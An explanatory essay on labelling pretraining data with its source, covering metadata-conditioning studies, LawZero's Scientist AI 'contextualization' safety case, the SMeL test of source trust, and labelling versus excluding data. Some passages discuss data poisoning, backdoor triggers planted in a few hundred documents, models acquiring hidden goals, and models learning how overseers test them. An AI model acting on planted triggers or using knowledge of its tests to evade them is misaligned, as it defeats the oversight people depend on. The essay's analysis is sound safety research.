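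Labels also don't settle disagreements between sources. Suppose 900 pages from unreliable sites state that a composer was born in Graz, and 100 pages from a reliable site state that it was Linz. A model that reproduces these frequencies without labels will answer "Graz" 90 per cent of the time. With labels, it can learn that one group of sites gives Graz and the other gives Linz. But if someone asks without naming a source, the model has to average over the sources:

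P(Graz) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The model again favours the unreliable answer. A developer could put a trusted source's web address before every question, or use only trusted text in the final phase of training, but both methods require a list of trusted sources.

Later studies found that the benefit depends on the length of the prompt. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues trained models on artificial languages, so they knew what each label meant. Labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the kind of text from it. With short prompts, models trained on labels did worse than models trained without them, probably because they had come to depend on the label. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used real web text and also found that URLs improved results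 only with longer prompts.

In the same study, labels giving a page's quality score or topic did not speed up training. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that fine-grained quality scores could help. Credibility scores like CrediBench's might therefore work better as labels than a simple "reliable" or "unreliable", though neither study tested credibility scores.

### Junk data and trusted tags

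Labels can also keep other text from crowding out useful knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each giving a date of birth, university, employer and a few other facts. They then measured how much of this information the models had stored. In some runs, seven-eighths of the training tokens came from "junk" biographies of so many other people that the model rarely saw the same one twice.

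| Training text | Times each useful biography appeared | Useful knowledge stored, compared with no junk |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Junk, no label | 100 | about 1/20 |
| Junk, useful text labelled | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Junk, no label | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Junk, useful text labelled | 300 | about 1 |

The label was a single marker in front of every useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning. The model could learn the meaning because the marked biographies appeared repeatedly, so remembering them improved its predictions. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name could serve as the label for web text.

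However, the junk was not false, and it never contradicted the useful biographies. The experiment shows that labels can affect which sources a model memorises, but not that they can help it favour true claims over false ones. The mechanism could even favour propaganda, because a network of sites that repeats a few claims thousands of times would, by this measure, look like a source worth memorising.

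*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing belief. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on synthetic text about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. Some statements linked a string to a person, for example by stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and each of these carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the second contradicted them.

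The researchers then fine-tuned the model on statements about new strings, without any questions, and this time the statements were correct under both tags. The model still answered questions about the new people better when the statements identifying them had the first tag. The effect was larger when the tags had more accurately indicated which statements were correct, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. One explanation they considered is that learning a reliably tagged statement and learning the answers that depend on it change the model's parameters in similar directions.

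This is the best evidence that a model can learn to give a source more weight without anyone rating the source. But the model used questions with known answers to learn which tag to favour. On the open web, it would need other dependable text to compare each source against.

### From "X" to "somebody wrote X"

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to build labels into the training text. It is designing a system called Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that a statement is true rather than predict the next word. LawZero calls the labelling step contextualization. Bengio (2025) called it a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

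The idea is that even when a sentence is false, it is true that somebody wrote it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it does not.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the formal design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The table applies this design to an invented sentence from a vitamin shop's website.

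| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect the text | Zinc tablets halve the length of a cold. |
| Check whether it is a measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement | It is none of these, so it counts as a "communication act" |
| Add the source and date | The shop's website stated on 3 March 2024: "Zinc tablets halve the length of a cold." |
| Propose reasons why the shop wrote it | Zinc tablets halve the length of a cold; the shop sells zinc tablets |
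| Estimate how likely each reason is to be true | A probability for each |

The third row is true even if zinc does nothing. A second component, the Explainer, generates the possible reasons in the fourth row, which must always include that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to the truth of every claim it processes. During training, these probabilities have to fit the rest of the data, including medical measurements and what other people wrote about zinc.

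The Predictor's target is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same evidence. Suppose the claim about zinc starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true. The shop would probably publish it either way, say with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, so seeing it published raises the odds only from 1:9 to 1.5:9, or about 14 per cent. Suppose an independent laboratory also reports the result, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Its report multiplies the odds by eight and raises the probability to about 57 per cent. The Predictor would be a neural network trained to approximate calculations like this one across millions of statements.

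Someone using the finished system could ask how likely a vitamin shop is to write this claim, or how likely the claim is to be true. The first probability should be high and the second much lower. An ordinary language model mainly learns to estimate the first.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this would protect a model from being misled by repetition. If people flooded the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, each page would make an ordinary model more likely to repeat the claim, but would only give the Predictor more information about the people who make it. They are probably right about a claim that conflicts with so much other evidence, but their argument is less certain for an obscure claim on 10,000 websites that seem unrelated but have the same owner. Unless the Predictor infers that the websites are connected, it will treat them as independent sources.

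### The whitelist inside the labels

Somebody still has to decide which statements enter the data as facts. The safety case reserves this status for direct measurements, program outputs and proofs, and Bengio would treat even the claims in a scientific paper as communication acts. Yet Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. LawZero adds the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 and the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. The smoking claim rests on decades of medical studies rather than a direct measurement, and somebody has to judge that those studies are good enough.

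The factual set is therefore a whitelist of statements instead of publishers. Parts of it are much easier to defend than a list of newspapers, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program again. Measurements are harder to defend. The false temperature at Charles de Gaulle Airport was a direct reading from an official thermometer, so it could have qualified as a fact. Mistakes in the factual set would do more damage than mistakes in other data, because the Predictor treats a factual record as certain and adjusts its other estimates to fit. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious predictions where errors are likely.

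A strict factual set would also be small and mostly about mathematics, code and measurements, so the Predictor might not learn what "it is true that" means in history or politics, where it would rarely see a confirmed fact. LawZero's answer is to require the Predictor to judge every claim. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of these unobserved statements could drift during training. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but could not completely rule this out.

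The communication acts need checking too. "*The Lancet* stated in 2019" is false if a forger put the journal's name on the page last week. Bengio accepts that developers must verify that a page came from the address on its label. A careful pipeline could instead record only what the crawler saw, such as that a page at a certain address displayed the journal's name on a certain day. That record would be accurate, but the model would have to infer whether the journal was the source.

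### What the safety case claims

LawZero aims to improve labelling, but its main worry is that models trained to imitate people and please users will acquire goals nobody chose. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the "heart" of the safety case is that training never rewards the Predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a filter that blocks risky answers, would raise the chance of a chosen kind of harm above a set limit. They prove that

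chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort randomly initialised Predictors into groups that fit the training target about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

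The proof is simple if both numbers are small, so most of the argument is about why they should be. Bengio and colleagues reason that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

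They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and the illustration probably makes the danger look much too rare, because a network's errors often have a common cause. A network that wrongly rated flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes at once, even without a hidden goal. Neither R nor C can be calculated in practice. A search that found many dangerous Predictors would refute a low estimate of R, but finding none would not confirm it.

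The argument also assumes that the Predictor gets close to its target, that the filter would be adequate if it did, and that facts are usually a better explanation for what people write than other causes are. The last assumption can fail when reputable sources share an error, as American newspapers did about Iraq's weapons. An "honest" Predictor, in the paper's sense, could still be confidently wrong in such a case.

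The safety case assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the system, which is its most important limit for a developer worried about planted text. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to partially protect against data poisoning, because a planted page shows only that somebody published it. But they do not claim that it protects against an attacker who systematically changes the training data or corrupts the labelling software.

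### No published prototype

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. The safety case specifies what contextualization must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for doing so. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's main components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

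Money may be a serious obstacle. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said LawZero had about $35 million in philanthropic funding, while a model that could match the leading ones would cost billions. He also doubted that the approach would produce more capable models, because companies would be investing in it if it did. Bengio replied that the companies were too focused on competing with each other to try a different approach.

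The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a more basic objection: a model that never acts cannot learn how the world works. Data can show that two things occur together, but without causal assumptions or experiments a system can't tell which causes the other. The post's conclusion is too strong, because the training data would include other people's experiments, such as drug trials. But most reports of those trials would be communication acts, so what the Predictor learned about causes would depend on how well it judged their authors.

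### Models that recognise a bad source and use it anyway

A label helps only if the model acts on it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents with their web addresses and told them to disregard untrustworthy sources. GPT-4o wrote most of the documents, imitating sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, the forum 4chan and a fan-fiction site. These described invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models could not already know the answers.

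The test has three tasks. In the first, the only document with an answer comes from an untrustworthy source, so the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one give different figures. The third asks for a factual summary, which should contain nothing from the bad source. The table shows how often models failed with 4chan as the bad source and Britannica as the good source, where there was one.

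| Model | Only 4chan has an answer | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

Models that reason before answering (the last three in the table) were good at choosing between contradictory sources. Most models still repeated a figure from 4chan when they had no better source, despite being told not to. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at this task, did so with 71.3 per cent of the fan-fiction stories. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family.

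The models could identify the better sources when asked. In one summary task, Gemini's reasoning stated that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. In a test with real news articles to which the researchers had added invented details, it declined to give the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, explaining that its two sources disagreed and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy.

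The failure rate is partly due to strict marking. Models were marked wrong for refusing to choose between Reuters and an unknown site, though refusing is much safer than repeating the unknown site's claim. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 may do considerably better.

An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), also found that models favoured pages that closely matched the question and largely ignored signs of quality such as scientific references. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that ordinary pretraining is part of the cause, because models learn from text without any record of its source. If so, poor scores on their test are a reason to try labels during training, as well as a warning that adding labels to a prompt is not enough.

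### Labels or exclusion

An early experiment, reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), compared labelling with exclusion. Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models on text that software had scored for faults such as offensive language or personal information. One method removed the worst text. Another kept everything but put one marker before good passages and a different one before bad passages. When prompted with the "good" marker, the model trained this way produced up to ten times less bad text than an ordinary model, with little loss of ability. Labelling generally balanced reducing bad text and preserving ability better than removal did, but the experiment only covered faults that software could detect in a sentence, and truth is much harder to score.

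Labelling lets a model learn what a rumour says and who spreads it, which should help it recognise the rumour in a user's question. It also keeps the accurate pages of a mixed site, such as the retired engineer's notes on pumps. Exclusion is safer when a site is almost entirely false, because a model can't repeat a claim that wasn't in its training data. Neither approach does much about errors in trusted journals, and labelling a journal as trusted would encourage the model to treat its errors as true.

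Planted text is the strongest reason to exclude sources rather than label them. A few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and no published test shows that labelling them with their web address would stop the trigger from working. The model might learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears with that address, or it might respond wherever the trigger appears. Labels would probably help more against planted opinions, if the model had learned to give unknown sites little weight.

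Labelling AI-written text avoids having to decide whether all of it is bad. A developer could mark the text it had generated itself and add the date of the crawl to everything else. From the date, the model could learn that a page saved in 2021 was almost certainly written by a human, without a detector. Labels could also preserve rare facts. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in human-written text wear red hats, and AI-written text never mentions them. In an even mixture, a model without labels would learn a rate of 0.5 per cent. A model with accurate labels could learn both rates and give the rate for human-written text when asked. If the labels were often wrong, the model would blend the two rates.

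The fourth kind is text about misbehaving AIs, and whether labels help with it depends on what the developer fears. A label such as "fiction" might make a model less likely to imitate the misbehaviour. LawZero expects contextualization to prevent imitation altogether, though *Alignment Pretraining* got its best results by adding examples of good behaviour. Labels don't help when the developer fears what the model will learn from the text. Millidge wanted to keep models from learning how their overseers test them, and a model that reads an accurately labelled description of those tests still learns how they work.
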